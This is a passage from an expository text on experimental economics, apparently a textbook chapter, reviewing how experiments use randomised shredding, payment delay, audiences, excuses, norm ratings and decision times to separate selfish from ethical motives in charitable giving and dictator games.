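Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, vary the probability p that a subject's choice takes effect, and the experimenters know exactly how this changes one component of the subject's utility. The subject writes down how much of a sum to donate, d, and seals the paper in an envelope. With probability p, which the subject knows, the experimenters open the envelope and carry out the decision. Otherwise they shred it unread, and the charity receives an amount fixed in advance.

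Some of what the subject wants depends on the decision's consequences, which occur only with probability p. This includes the money they keep, the help the charity gets, and the good opinion of whoever reads the decision. A duty to decide rightly applies whether or not anyone opens the envelope. Chen and Schonger take the idea from Kant, who held that a person must not lie even to a murderer asking where a friend is hiding.

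Someone who cares only about consequences will choose the same d at every p. Suppose that at some p they write $4 when they could have written $3. Then they must like the outcome of donating $4 at least as much as the outcome of donating $3. Otherwise, writing $3 would have given them the same chance of something better, and the same result if the envelope was shredded. And if the $4 outcome is at least as good, writing $4 is at least as good as writing $3 at every other p too. The proof assumes only that people don't pick a gamble when another is better by their own ranking of outcomes (*first-order stochastic dominance*). It therefore covers many people who violate expected utility theory, including those who follow cumulative prospect theory.

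Someone who ranks decisions by duty and uses consequences only to break ties also chooses the same d at every p. The duty ranking doesn't depend on p, and breaking ties is a choice by consequences alone, which the previous argument covers.

A person who trades duty off against consequences behaves differently. Let C(d) be the value of the consequences if the experimenters carry out the decision, K the value of the fixed outcome if they don't, and D(d) the value of the decision as a matter of duty. The person maximises

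pC(d) + (1 − p)K + D(d)

At the best donation, a tiny change in d neither raises nor lowers this total. Writing C′ and D′ for the slopes of C and D,

pC′(d) + D′(d) = 0, so D′(d)/C′(d) = −p

For example, let C = −(d − 2)² and D = −(d − 5)². This person would donate $2 if only consequences counted and $5 if only duty did. The best donation is (2p + 5)/(p + 1).

| Probability p | Donation d | D′/C′ at that donation |
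|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.50 | −1 |
| 0.5 | $4.00 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | $4.40 | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | $4.86 | −0.05 |

An analyst who sees only the first two columns can work out the third. At $4.40, for instance, the slope of D is a quarter as steep as the slope of C and has the opposite sign. Here, cutting p from 1 to 0.25 cuts the weight on consequences to exactly a quarter, whereas in the earlier examples the experimenter could change λ but didn't know by how much.

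The method reveals the ratio only over the donations it produces. Since p can't exceed 1, the analyst never sees this person donate less than $3.50, so never observes the $2 donation that consequences alone would favour. An analyst who assumes that both curves are quadratic can work out both peaks and the relative strength of the two motives from donations at three probabilities. Without such an assumption, the ratio doesn't determine either curve. For example, multiplying both slopes by d leaves the best donation unchanged at every p but changes C, which originally ranked donations of $1 and $3 equally and now ranks $1 higher.

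C also differs from S, and D from E, because C includes all concern for what happens to other people. The giver in the $10 example weighs two utilities against each other, but both depend only on who ends up with what, so that person gives $4 at every p. A person who feels bound to give at least $4 and keeps the rest also gives $4 at every p. Someone who follows S on some days and a sense of duty on others would give nothing or $5, with the same frequencies at every p. A donation that changes with p is therefore evidence of one kind of divided self, in which the ethical part concerns the act itself and the person trades it off against results.

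### What people wrote down

Chen and Schonger ran the shredding experiment in Zurich with subjects aged 18 to 30, most of whom had 20 Swiss francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. The experimenters demonstrated the shredder and opened its bin to show that it really destroyed the paper. A wheel with 16 numbers then decided which envelopes they would open. Each subject faced a probability of either 15/16 or 3/16. Of 264 subjects, 71 had their envelopes opened, and the results come from those 71. (The wheel picked them at random, so leaving out the others shouldn't bias the comparison.)

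They donated 25 per cent of the money on average when the decision was likely to take effect and 38 per cent when it was unlikely to. The evidence is not strong because there were so few envelopes. The difference in averages is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though a test of medians gives a p-value of 0.04.

In a second experiment, 902 subjects on the online labour platform MTurk could each share a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross. Their decision took effect with a probability of 100, 67, 33, 5 or 1 per cent. Donations rose steadily as the probability fell, from 18 per cent of the bonus when the decision was certain to take effect to 27 per cent when it had a 1 per cent chance. Chen and Schonger describe this as a rise of a third, because the fitted slope of 7 percentage points is about a third of the average donation. The effect is significant at the 5 per cent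 level.

Both results are consistent with D peaking at a larger donation than C. As p approaches zero, the donation approaches the one that duty alone would favour. Chen and Schonger fitted a simple curve to the online data and estimated that donation at 25 per cent of the bonus, well short of an equal split. Each subject saw only one probability, so the data describe the group and don't trace D′/C′ for any individual. Asking each person at several probabilities would trace it, but Chen and Schonger avoided this because people who see two versions of a question may think the experimenter expects two different answers.

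If they are right, many giving experiments overstate generosity. Researchers often ask for several decisions and then carry out one at random, as Andreoni and Miller did with their eight budgets. Each decision has a one-in-eight chance of taking effect, so the person maximises C/8 + D, which is equivalent to maximising C + 8D. Because this chance is the same for every budget, the choices can still pass GARP, but the utility function they reveal gives duty eight times the weight it would have in a single decision that was certain to take effect.

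### Other reasons to give more when it counts less

The most serious rival explanation is fairness in expected outcomes. Someone might want the charity to receive $4 on average, given the chance that the shredder cancels their decision. If a cancelled decision leaves the charity with nothing and p is 0.8, this person writes $5, since 0.8 × 5 = 4. The amount they write rises as p falls, for a reason unrelated to duty.

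The invariance proof doesn't rule such people out, because they may violate the dominance condition. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?*, describe someone who regards two outcomes as equally good but prefers an even chance of each to odds of two to one. This violates dominance, which requires the person to be indifferent. Ismail and Peeters similarly conclude that a person who satisfies expected utility theory both in the game and in the matching gamble against chance can't also prefer equal expected payoffs.

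To test the explanation, Chen and Schonger varied what the charity received when they shredded the envelope. It received nothing for half the subjects and the entire sum for the other half. In the second case, someone who has $10 and wants the charity to average $4 should write *less* as p falls. At p = 0.8, shredding gives the charity 0.2 × $10 = $2 on average, so they write $2.50 to supply the other 0.8 × $2.50 = $2. The table shows average donations in Zurich.

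| Chance that the decision takes effect | Charity gets nothing if shredded | Charity gets everything if shredded |
|---|---|---|
| 15 in 16 | 28% | 20% |
| 3 in 16 | 40% | 34% |

Donations rose in both columns. If people were aiming for a particular expected outcome, donations would have fallen in the second. The online experiment shows the same pattern, with slopes of about −7 points when the Red Cross otherwise got nothing and −6 when it otherwise got the full 50 cents, though neither slope is statistically significant on its own. The data are clear evidence against expected fairness as the main cause, but they don't rule out that a minority of people aim for it.

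Another possibility is that people avoid the effort of working out the best donation when it will probably never happen, and instead fall back on a rule such as giving half. If so, they should decide faster when p is low. In Zurich, participants took about the same time at every probability. Online, where Chen and Schonger could time only the whole session, participants were quicker when the decision was certain to count, the opposite of the prediction.

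A harder problem is that shredding doesn't hide the decision from the person who made it. Someone who wants to think well of themselves can do so by writing a large number, and at p = 3/16 the expected cost is less than a fifth of what it would be if the choice were certain to take effect. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty, partly because economists usually model self-image as an investment with later benefits. But both enter the formula as D, so the choices don't separate them. If D is mostly self-image, it arguably belongs in S. The online experiment has a similar weakness involving other people. The researchers saw every decision, including those they never carried out, so an MTurk worker with a 1 per cent chance of having to pay could look generous to them at almost no expected cost.

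Evidence from outside these experiments is mixed. Chen and Schonger cite a study of bone marrow registries in which people from ethnic groups less likely to be called to donate were more willing to sign up. However, those probabilities were not randomly assigned, and people on a registry can still back out. Some experiments comparing real and hypothetical dictator games have also found no significant difference in giving.

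### Paying later

Delay might weaken the wish to keep the money without changing the person's ethical view. In *Temptation and Social Preference* (Noor and Ren, 2011), dictators gave significantly more when payment was delayed. This fits the assumption that the temptation to be selfish weakens as the payoff becomes more distant.

In an infinite-horizon version of that model, Noor and Ren make the assumption precise. Suppose that each period of waiting multiplies the ethical value of an option by δ and its temptation value by a smaller number, κ. Applied to S and E, a choice whose results are t periods away maximises

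δᵗE + κᵗS, which is equivalent to E + (κ/δ)ᵗS

Since κ/δ is below 1, the second term fades as t grows, and choices about the distant future approach those of someone who follows E alone. The giver of $4 in the original example has λ = 0.2, so S has a quarter of the weight of E. A delay that halves this ratio raises the gift to $4.44, and a very long delay raises it almost to $5. The experimenter knows p in the shredding experiment but doesn't know κ/δ here, and so can tell from a short delay only whether E favors a larger or smaller gift than the one made without delay. Estimating the gift that E favors requires a very long delay.

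Other evidence fits the idea that selfishness is the temptation. Martinsson and Wollbrant (2023), in *Reconciling pro-social vs. selfish behavior*, varied how likely dictators were to notice a conflict between acting selfishly and acting well. Dictators with more self-control gave more, but only when the conflict was easy to notice.

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) explain the effect of delay without appealing to temptation. In their model, some of the utility from giving arrives when a person decides to give, because other people approve and the person avoids the discomfort of saying no. The payment comes later. Suppose refusing a $5 request feels as bad as losing $4.50, and paying $5 next month feels like paying $4.25 today. The person refuses to give now but agrees to give next month. If asked again next month, with payment due at once, the person would refuse.

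This person has no ethical utility, yet the limit argument would imply that they have a generous one. They would promise more the further off the payment was, because promising gets them out of an awkward conversation and the distant payment matters little to them. In Noor and Ren's account, delay weakens S relative to E, whereas in Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's it weakens the cost of paying relative to the immediate social reward for agreeing.

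Offering people a binding pledge can help distinguish the temptation account from the social one. Someone who expects to be tempted should want to bind themselves, while someone who agreed only to avoid saying no should want a way out. In follow-up studies, people who chose to give later but not now strongly preferred flexibility. This favours the social account, but not decisively. Noor and Ren note that a tempted person may also fail to commit, because keeping the selfish option open can itself be tempting.

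If temptation fades gradually, longer delays should also have larger effects. In *Future altruism*, Yi, Charlton and colleagues (2011) asked people to choose between hypothetical rewards for themselves and for others. Any delay made them more generous towards distant people, but a long delay had no significantly greater effect than a short one. In a field experiment that Andreoni and Serra-Garcia discuss, existing donors were more willing to increase their regular gifts if the increase began in about two weeks or six. Perhaps most of the temptation disappears once the money is not immediately available. But at least one experiment in which people divided real work instead of money found no change in generosity over time.

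Delaying the payment usually delays the benefit to the recipient too, so both components may shift. If S and E fade at the same rate, the gift stays at $4 and the analyst wrongly concludes that there was no temptation. Delay may also make people think about their reputation. In *Short-sighted greed?*, Sjåstad asked 410 people to focus on either the present or the future before a hypothetical dictator game. Those who focused on the future gave 36 per cent more if the choice was public, but no more if it was private. An analyst who attributed the extra public giving to E would mistake a wish to look good for ethical utility.

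### Being watched

In 2009, Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim ran a dictator game that varied how much recipients could learn about the person deciding their payment. The recipients were in the room, but a random device sometimes overruled the dictator. Recipients knew how likely this was and saw what they received, but didn't know whether the dictator or the device had chosen it.

This makes it harder for the recipient to tell whether the dictator was selfish. Suppose four dictators in ten would keep everything, and the device gives the recipient nothing whenever it takes over. If it never takes over, a recipient who gets nothing knows that the dictator was responsible. If it takes over half the time, 70 recipients in 100 get nothing, and the dictator is responsible for only 20 of those 70 cases, or 29 per cent. Andreoni and Bernheim found that dictators gave less as the device became more likely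 to take over. Many gave exactly the small amount that the device might have given, and when the experimenters changed that amount from nothing to $1, the selfish gifts changed to match. That would be hard to explain if the dictators cared only about money.

A lower chance that a decision would take effect made people less generous in Andreoni and Bernheim's 2009 experiment but more generous in Chen and Schonger's. The results differ because of what the audience could infer. In Chen and Schonger's experiment, Doctors Without Borders did not know who the subjects were, so a lower chance had no effect on what it thought of them. In Andreoni and Bernheim's, a lower chance also gave subjects an excuse for giving less.

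The audience experiment relies on the assumption that being identifiable changes only the value of appearing fair. If the dictators also felt a duty to decide rightly, as Chen and Schonger's subjects seem to have, a lower p would have pushed their gifts up while the chance to hide pushed them down. The observed fall would then understate their concern for appearances. An audience can also change λ by reminding people of what they think is right, in which case the difference between public and private gifts overstates that concern.

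### Risk and ignorance as excuses

People can also use an excuse to ease their own conscience. Noor and Ren describe a study by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which subjects divided two tasks between themselves and a partner. One task gave a chance to win money, and the other was dull and unpaid. Subjects could flip a coin in private to help them decide. Among those who flipped it, 90 per cent gave themselves the better task. If everyone who won the toss took that task, about four in five of those who lost must have taken it too.

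Not knowing can serve the same purpose. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, dictators chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. One option gave the recipient $5 and the other gave $1, with each equally likely to be the $5 one. Dictators could find out which was which before choosing. According to Noor and Ren, 44 per cent chose not to, and 86 per cent of those took the $6. Looking and then always giving the recipient $5 would have lowered their own average payment by 50 cents and raised the recipient's from $3 to $5.

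People often give less to a charity when there is a risk that the donation will do no good. They may dislike that risk, or they may welcome it as an excuse to keep their money. In 2016, the economist Christine Exley tested whether people use risk as an excuse. She first had people choose between risky and certain payments to the same party, either themselves or a charity. They had nothing to gain by making excuses in these choices, and they treated risk in their own payment and risk in the charity's very similarly. She then had them choose between money for themselves and money for the charity. They became more averse to risk in the charity's payment and less averse to risk in their own.

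A single utility function over outcomes can't explain someone using risk as an excuse to give less. Suppose someone values every $2 for the charity as much as $1 for themselves, and values an even chance of $20 for the charity as much as a certain $9 for it. They should then value the gamble at $4.50 of their own money. If they use risk as an excuse, they might take $3.50 for themselves instead of the gamble. But they prefer the gamble to a certain $8 for the charity, and that $8 to $3.50 for themselves, so their preferences form a cycle.

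Exley's comparison assumes that an excuse reduces the weight on the charity but does not change attitudes to risk. A donor could sincerely think that unreliable programmes deserve less support, in which case risk would also change E. But such a donor should also avoid risky payments when both options go to the charity. Confusion about comparing unlike things is a less likely explanation, because it doesn't explain why people would value the charity's gambles less and their own more.

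An excuse can also make the people with the strongest ethics look the most selfish. Noor and Ren cite research by Kristine Ehrich and Julie Irwin on shoppers who avoided finding out whether a product was ethical, such as whether the wood in furniture came from an endangered rainforest. The shoppers who said they cared most about the issue were the most likely to avoid the information. An analyst who took their failure to ask for indifference would have ranked the shoppers' concern in the wrong order. Ehrich and Irwin could see the pattern only because they also asked the shoppers how much they cared.

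## Measuring each component on its own

An analyst who measured S and E separately, as Ehrich and Irwin measured their shoppers' concern, could work out λ from choices in which the two conflict. This takes three sets of choices:

- Choices that affect only the chooser, such as gambles over their own money, give S.
- *Spectator choices*, which are choices between outcomes for other people in which the chooser has nothing at stake, give E.
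- Choices that set the chooser's interests against someone else's give the mixing rule.

### A worked example

Suppose someone values a chance p of winning any sum of money at p² times that sum. For instance, a 50% chance of winning $16 is worth $4 to them. The curve S = √x fits these values, since ½√16 = √4, and the only other curves that fit are rescalings of this one.

The same person then decides for two strangers, Ann and Ben. Ann has $10 and Ben has nothing, but each dollar taken from Ann becomes $3 for Ben. The person takes $7.50, which leaves Ann with $2.50 and gives Ben $22.50. Someone who cared only about the total would have taken all $10, while $2.50 would have been enough to make the two equal. From enough choices like this at different rates, the analyst finds that E is the sum of the square roots of the two strangers' payoffs.

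Finally, the person divides $10 between themselves and a stranger, and gives $2. If their ethics treat them as just another person like Ann or Ben, then E = √x + √y, and the weighted sum is

λ√x + (1 − λ)(√x + √y) = √x + (1 − λ)√y

This is highest when y/x = (1 − λ)². A gift of $2 makes y/x equal to ¼, so λ = 0.5.

One gift is enough to determine λ, so any further gift tests the model. If the experimenter now triples gifts, a person with these utilities and λ = 0.5 should give $4.29. A different amount would mean that S, E or λ has changed, or that the person does not combine S and E as a weighted sum.

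The example assumes that the person's ethics give their own interests no extra weight. Suppose instead they think that everyone may count their own interests twice, so that E = 2√x + √y. This E is highest when they give $2, so someone who gives $2 is fully living up to their ethics and has λ = 0. Spectator choices can't reveal this extra weight, because the chooser is not one of the people affected.

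Choices about the chooser's own money also reflect the value an impartial E assigns to that money, but this doesn't distort the measurement here because S and E have the same curve.

### Putting S and E on one scale

The first two sets of choices determine the shapes of S and E but not their units, and λ depends on those units. The table shows four ways to scale the utilities of the person who gives $2.

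| Scaling | λ |
|---|---|
| S = √x and E = √x + √y | 0.50 |
| S = √x and E = ½√x + ½√y | 0.33 |
| S and E each run from 0 to 1 over the ways of dividing $10 | 0.71 |
| S and E each run from 0 to 1 over the same menu with gifts tripled | 0.50 |

Rescaling both functions to run from 0 to 1 makes λ depend on the menu. When the person divides $10, √x ranges from 0 to 3.16, while √x + √y ranges only from 3.16 to 4.47. Giving both the same range therefore enlarges E relative to S, so E needs a smaller weight to produce the same choices. If gifts are worth three times as much, √x + √y also varies by 3.16, so both functions are rescaled by the same factor and λ returns to 0.5.

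We can't tell from any of the three sets of choices which scaling is right. The first row uses the convention that the chooser's own dollar counts equally in S and in E, which is reasonable if the analyst states it. The predicted gift is $4.29 under all four scalings.

### Do people value others' outcomes the same way when it costs them?

The design assumes that S and E stay the same across sets of choices. Suppose a person treats Ann and Ben equally as a spectator, but comes to see a stranger as half as deserving once their own money is involved. E is then √x + ½√y, which ranks outcomes the same way as 2√x + √y. The analyst again reports λ = 0.5, although the person is acting entirely on the ethics they hold at that moment.

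Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, tested a closely related assumption by comparing choices for others that required the chooser to give something up with choices that did not. Their sample was 267 American adults on the online platform Prolific, after they excluded 33 people who repeatedly chose plainly worse options.

The experimenters first measured how each participant valued risk and delay in their own payments. The median participant, for example, was indifferent between a certain $9 and a 50% chance of $18.50. For such a person, they multiplied both amounts by 1.5, to a certain $13.50 and a 50% chance of $27.75, and made someone else the recipient. They then asked how much money the participant would need to receive instead of each payment to the other person.

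For themselves, the participant found the certain payment and the gamble equally good. If giving the other person the certain payment was worth $6 of the participant's own money and giving them the gamble was worth only $5, the participant was more averse to risk for the other person than for themselves. This assumes that multiplying both payments by 1.5 doesn't change which one is better. In the costless version, the participant chose between certain and risky payments that all went to the other person. The questions about time replaced the gamble with a payment after 7 or 14 days.

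The costly questions identified 54 participants (20 per cent) as selfish in the risk tasks and 31 (12 per cent) in the time tasks. These people took almost any payment for themselves over any benefit to the other person. The costless version cannot detect them, because a selfish person has no reason to prefer either answer. It classed at least half of the participants selfish in the risk tasks as more averse to risk for themselves than for others, as if they had views about how much risk a stranger should bear.

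The methods also disagree about everyone else. The table leaves out the selfish participants.

| Compared with their attitude for the other person, for themselves participants are | Costly choices | Costless choices |
|---|---|---|
| **50% chance of the prize:** more risk-averse | 24% | 63% |
| equally risk-averse | 31% | 12% |
| less risk-averse | 45% | 25% |
| **80% chance of the prize:** more risk-averse | 28% | 56% |
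| equally risk-averse | 33% | 8% |
| less risk-averse | 39% | 36% |
| **7 days' delay:** more impatient | 33% | 45% |
| equally impatient | 42% | 20% |
| less impatient | 24% | 34% |
| **14 days' delay:** more impatient | 28% | 48% |
| equally impatient | 43% | 24% |
| less impatient | 29% | 28% |

When choosing cost them money, the largest group was more cautious with the other person's payment than with their own, but when it was free, most people were more cautious with their own. Choices about delay showed no consistent difference between self and other when choosing cost money. When it was free, the choices suggest that people are more impatient for themselves.

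An analyst who estimated E from the costless choices would therefore predict the costly ones badly. Earlier costless experiments also had conflicting results. Agranov and colleagues cite one in which management students in India took more risk for others than for themselves, and another in which people took less risk for others.

Agranov and colleagues trust the costly choices more, because they think people consider another person's outcome more carefully when it competes with their own money. But self-interest may have distorted those choices, since the participants' extra caution with the other person's money resembles the way Exley's subjects used risk as an excuse. If the participants were making excuses too, the costless choices are closer to E.

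Agranov and colleagues also fitted a formula in which a payment of x is worth x raised to some power, and a lower power means more aversion to risk. From the costly choices, they estimate a power of 0.62 for the participant's own money and 0.55 for the other person's. With these powers, the participant values a 50% chance of $20 for themselves the same as getting $6.54 for sure, and a 50% chance of $20 for the other person the same as that person getting $5.67 for sure. They found no significant difference in the costless choices.

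This estimate is less convincing than the direct comparison in the table, because the formula has no separate weight on the other person's money. At $13.50, lowering the power from 0.62 to 0.55 reduces the value of a payment by 17 per cent, the same effect as caring 17 per cent less about the other person. Some of what looks like caution on another's behalf may therefore be indifference. The direct comparison avoids this problem because caring less lowers the value of the certain payment and the gamble by the same proportion. The missing weight may also explain why individual fits classify 81 per cent of participants as more risk-averse for others, about twice the share in the table.

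The costly choices also better predicted participants' answers to a question the researchers had held back. That question was itself a costly choice, because it asked participants to weigh a guaranteed payment to themselves against a risky or delayed payment to the other person. The costless data contain no information about how much participants value another person's money relative to their own, so they could hardly have predicted the answers better.

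### Paying people to say what is appropriate

An experimenter can ask people what they think is right instead of inferring E from their choices, but people need a reason to answer carefully. In 2013, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced a method that uses a financial incentive. Participants read about a decision and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating in their group.

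Carpenter and Robbett (2022), in *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, used this method to see how much apparent concern for others is really a wish to do what is considered appropriate. They had 399 people make 45 choices between two divisions of money, and paid another 199 to rate the same options. They then fitted the choices with

W = (1 − w)x + wy + γN

where w is the weight on the other person's money, N is an option's average rating, from −1 to 1, and γ is the strength of the wish to follow the norm. The weight w can differ depending on whether the chooser ends up ahead of the other person or behind.

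About half the choosers had an excuse for a selfish outcome, because a computer might cut them off at a random moment and pick the option that paid them more. The table shows w when the chooser is ahead.

| | w without the norm in the model | w with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| No excuse available | 0.336 | 0.263 |
| Excuse available | 0.339 | 0.216 |

Carpenter and Robbett estimate that the average person would give up 52 cents to raise a poorer person's payment by $1 when they leave out the norm, and 32 cents when they include it. Leaving out the norm therefore overstated concern for the worse off by about 60 per cent. The drop is clear for the people who had an excuse but borderline for those who didn't (p = 0.058).

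There was no such drop in w for choosers who were behind. Raters thought it clearly appropriate for someone who is ahead to make a sacrifice that helps the other person, but slightly more appropriate for someone who is behind not to make one.

People differed sharply in ways the averages don't show. Carpenter and Robbett sorted them with a finite mixture model, which estimates several types at once. Among those without an excuse, about half were strong altruists, whose estimated w hardly changed when the norm was added to the model. Another 42 per cent looked like moderate altruists until the model included the norm, but then they put no significant weight on the money of people worse off than themselves.

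The split between concern and norm-following depends on the shape of the formula. Raters based their judgements on the same payoffs that the choosers saw, so if N had been a straight-line function of x and y, its effect would have merged with w, and any value of γ would have fitted equally well. The estimate of γ comes from how the ratings depart from a straight line. A person whose concern for others is curved, like the √y in the worked example, could therefore appear to be following a norm.

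Carpenter and Robbett also asked whether people might simply be following their own differing ideas of the norm. They simulated choosers who always picked whichever option an individual rater had scored as more appropriate. When ahead and without an excuse, the simulated choosers had a w of 0.98, which means they put almost all the weight on the poorer person's money. The real choosers had a w of 0.34, about a third of the way from complete selfishness to the simulated result. If the ratings were E, and the weights on the two people's money add up to 1 in both S and E, the average λ would be about 0.66.

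### People who agree about what is right and act differently

That calculation takes S and λ from the people who chose and E from different people. In *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025), 430 of the 575 participants both judged and chose, while 75 only judged and 70 only chose.

In the basic task, two players earned points, and one could then take a bonus that wiped out the other's points. In a second version, a lottery wiped out the other player's points, and the first player could either take the bonus or give it up to restore them. The payoffs were the same in both versions, but people judged destroying points more harshly than not restoring them. The people judging earned money for predicting what most other participants would say, much as in Krupka and Weber's method.

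The judges largely agreed. On a scale from 0 ("very socially inappropriate") to 1 ("very socially appropriate"), the first group gave generous acts an average of 0.82 and selfish ones 0.26. Yet the people making the choices took the generous option only 33 per cent of the time, and individual rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

Judgements predicted behaviour well across situations but explained very little of the difference between people. Average ratings accounted for 77 per cent of the variation between sets of payoffs in how often people acted selfishly. Among the first 72 participants who did both tasks, those who judged selfish acts more harshly were not significantly more generous (r = −0.15). In a later group of 358, the relationship was significant but still weak (r = −0.36), accounting for about 13 per cent of the variation in generosity. People who never acted generously gave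 much the same ratings as everyone else.

A divided-self model can explain some of this, but not all of it, by assuming that people share an E and differ in λ. When judging, people were especially concerned with how badly off the poorer player was, but when choosing, they were more concerned with whether the other player's loss exceeded their own bonus. Someone with S = x and the E implied by the ratings would still care about the poorer player to some degree when choosing, unless λ was 1, yet the poorer player's score had no significant effect in the first group of choosers.

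Some direct evidence also suggests that E is not stable. Participants who judged selfish acts before making their own choices rated them slightly more harshly than those who chose first. Perhaps people who had just taken the bonus were reluctant to condemn doing so.

### Is the shared norm the person's own ethics?

Both studies paid participants to predict other people's ratings. A vegetarian in a town of meat-eaters earns the bonus by rating a steak dinner "very appropriate", whatever they think of it. Lugrin and colleagues say their method measures the group's norm, not each participant's private standards. This makes the weak relationship between a person's ratings and their behaviour less surprising, since the ratings contain little information about what that person thinks is right.

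Ratings can also change when private ethics do not. Lugrin and colleagues showed some participants strict judgements by earlier participants, and those who saw them gave stricter ratings. Anyone who wanted the bonus would have made this change, even if they disagreed with the judgements. Participants who never acted generously also changed their ratings without changing their behaviour.

A norm may be a different kind of thing from E, which ranks outcomes. In *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020) propose that the appropriateness of an outcome depends on what else was possible. For each outcome, they add up how much better off each person would have been under every alternative that person prefers. The norm is the outcome with the smallest total across everyone.

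If people value money in proportion to its amount, this theory makes an equal split the norm when a person can divide $10 in any way. But suppose the only options are to keep everything, give $2 or give $5:

| Option | Chooser's dissatisfaction | Stranger's dissatisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 7 |
| Give $2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Give $5 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0 | 8 |

Giving $2 is now the norm, and giving $5 is the least appropriate of the three. Few people would rank $5 last, but whenever a norm depends on the menu, an analyst who measures it on one menu and uses it as E on another will sometimes reverse a person's ethical ranking.

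Kimbrough and Vostroknutov wanted a theory like this because an economist who can measure a new norm for every situation can explain almost any behaviour. Their formula limits that freedom, but it gives everyone in a situation the same norm, so it can't represent people who disagree about what is right. For example, when the chooser was poorer than the other person, Carpenter and Robbett's raters split roughly evenly between those who thought it appropriate to help the richer person and those who thought it appropriate to reduce the gap.

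### Ethical rankings that cost nothing to state

An experimenter could avoid the problem of shared norms by asking people to rank outcomes by their own view of what is right. But the experimenter would then have no correct answer to pay them for, so they would lose no money by giving a noble ranking to look good or a careless one to finish sooner.

Making people pay to back up their rankings doesn't solve this, because their answers then also depend on S. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* studied people who saw one player treat another unfairly and could pay to punish the offender or help the victim. When intervening was costly, they behaved as if the inequality between the two players barely existed. An analyst who inferred E from those choices would conclude that the inequality hardly mattered to them, when they may have thought it wrong but too expensive to correct.

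Spectator choices are a compromise, because they have real consequences for someone else but none for the chooser. If λ is fixed and below 1, a person who cares only about S and E should choose the option with the highest E, whatever the exact value of λ, because S is the same for every option.

λ does affect how reliably a spectator chooses the option E favours. Suppose that in a random utility model a person with λ = 0.5 picks that option 88 per cent of the time. A person with the same E and the same random error but λ = 0.9 picks it only 60 per cent of the time, because E has a fifth of the weight. At λ = 1 the figure is 50 per cent. Spectator choices are therefore the weakest evidence about the ethics of the most selfish people. A stated ranking might be better evidence, and Lugrin and colleagues' selfish participants did know what others considered right. But a selfish person who ranks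 outcomes sensibly may only be describing other people's ethics.

Spectators can still have something at stake, because they may want to look good to the experimenter or to themselves. Comparing the choices they make in private with those they make in front of an audience would help with the first motive but not the second.

### What decision times add

Experimenters can also record how long people take to decide. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, used decision times to separate what people value from the mistakes they make. In their experiment, 51 men each made 180 choices in a brain scanner. Each time, the participant could accept a proposed payment to himself and another to a partner, or reject the proposal so that they would get $50 each. One proposed payment was always above $50 and the other below.

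In their model, a person builds up evidence for or against the proposal from moment to moment:

new evidence = old evidence + a(x − 50) + b(y − 50) + noise

Here x and y are the proposed payments to the participant and his partner, and a and b are the weights on them. The participant accepts when the evidence reaches an upper threshold and rejects when it reaches a lower one. Both thresholds move towards zero as time passes. Clear choices are quick because the evidence moves steadily in one direction, while close choices are slower and noise is more likely to affect the outcome.

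On average, a was 0.006 and b was 0.001, so at those values the model favoured the generous choice only if the partner gained more than $6 for each dollar the participant gave up. Participants chose generously 21 per cent of the time, and these choices took 2.30 seconds, compared with 2.13 for selfish ones. The model predicts this gap without any struggle between a selfish impulse and a moral one, because decisions take longer when the options are close in value, as they usually were when these men chose generously.

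Hutcherson and colleagues estimate that 49 per cent of generous choices were mistakes, compared with 10 per cent of selfish ones. For example, if the selfish option is better for someone in 90 choices out of 100, and they err a tenth of the time, they make nine generous choices by mistake and nine on purpose. Lower thresholds produce more mistakes and therefore more generosity, even though the weights on the two payments stay the same. Choices alone might not distinguish a hasty person from a kind one, but the hasty person also decides faster.

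However, what counts as a mistake depends on the model. A person who follows E on one choice in ten and S on the rest would make generous choices that fixed values of a and b can't explain, and many of them would count as errors under the model.

The researchers looked for independent evidence in the brain scans. After each choice, a computer had a 40 per cent chance of reversing it. In a region that responds to the value of outcomes, activity was relatively higher when the computer reversed a generous choice than when it reversed a selfish one, even after adjusting for the money received. The higher activity could reflect relief that a mistake had been undone. But if Chen and Schonger are right about duty, someone who gave out of duty would also be glad to have the gift cancelled, since they had already done the right thing by choosing to give.

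The model's weighted sum of the two payments, ax + by, is a single utility function W. A person with only that function would make the same choices and take the same time to decide, so the two weights are not S and E either. Different brain areas responded to the participant's payment and to the partner's, but this does not establish two utilities, because anyone whose W depends on both payments has to register both.

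Letting the weights vary doesn't remove this difficulty. *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* adds a weight on fairness to a similar model, and estimates the weights separately for recipients who differ in how deserving and how needy they are. If b is higher for a needy recipient, need may have changed E, by making the person think giving is more right, or λ, by making them more willing to do what they already thought right.

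Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on a paper with that title, argue that even if intuitive choices are fast, fast choices may not be intuitive. This is an objection to some researchers' hope that decision times would at least show which motive comes first. They reason that if generous choices are quick, generosity is the instinct and selfishness the result of reflection.

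Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed how easily response times can mislead about whether selfishness is instinctive. In a dictator game with 25 participants, selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the options made selfishness attractive, and participants chose it 64 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared choices in which one option was better by the same amount, selfish and generous choices took equally long.

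In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the difference. They asked 175 people in groups of four to decide how much of 40 points to contribute to a common pool, and varied how much every member received for each point contributed.

| Payment to each member per point contributed | Contribution by the faster half | Contribution by the slower half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
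| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

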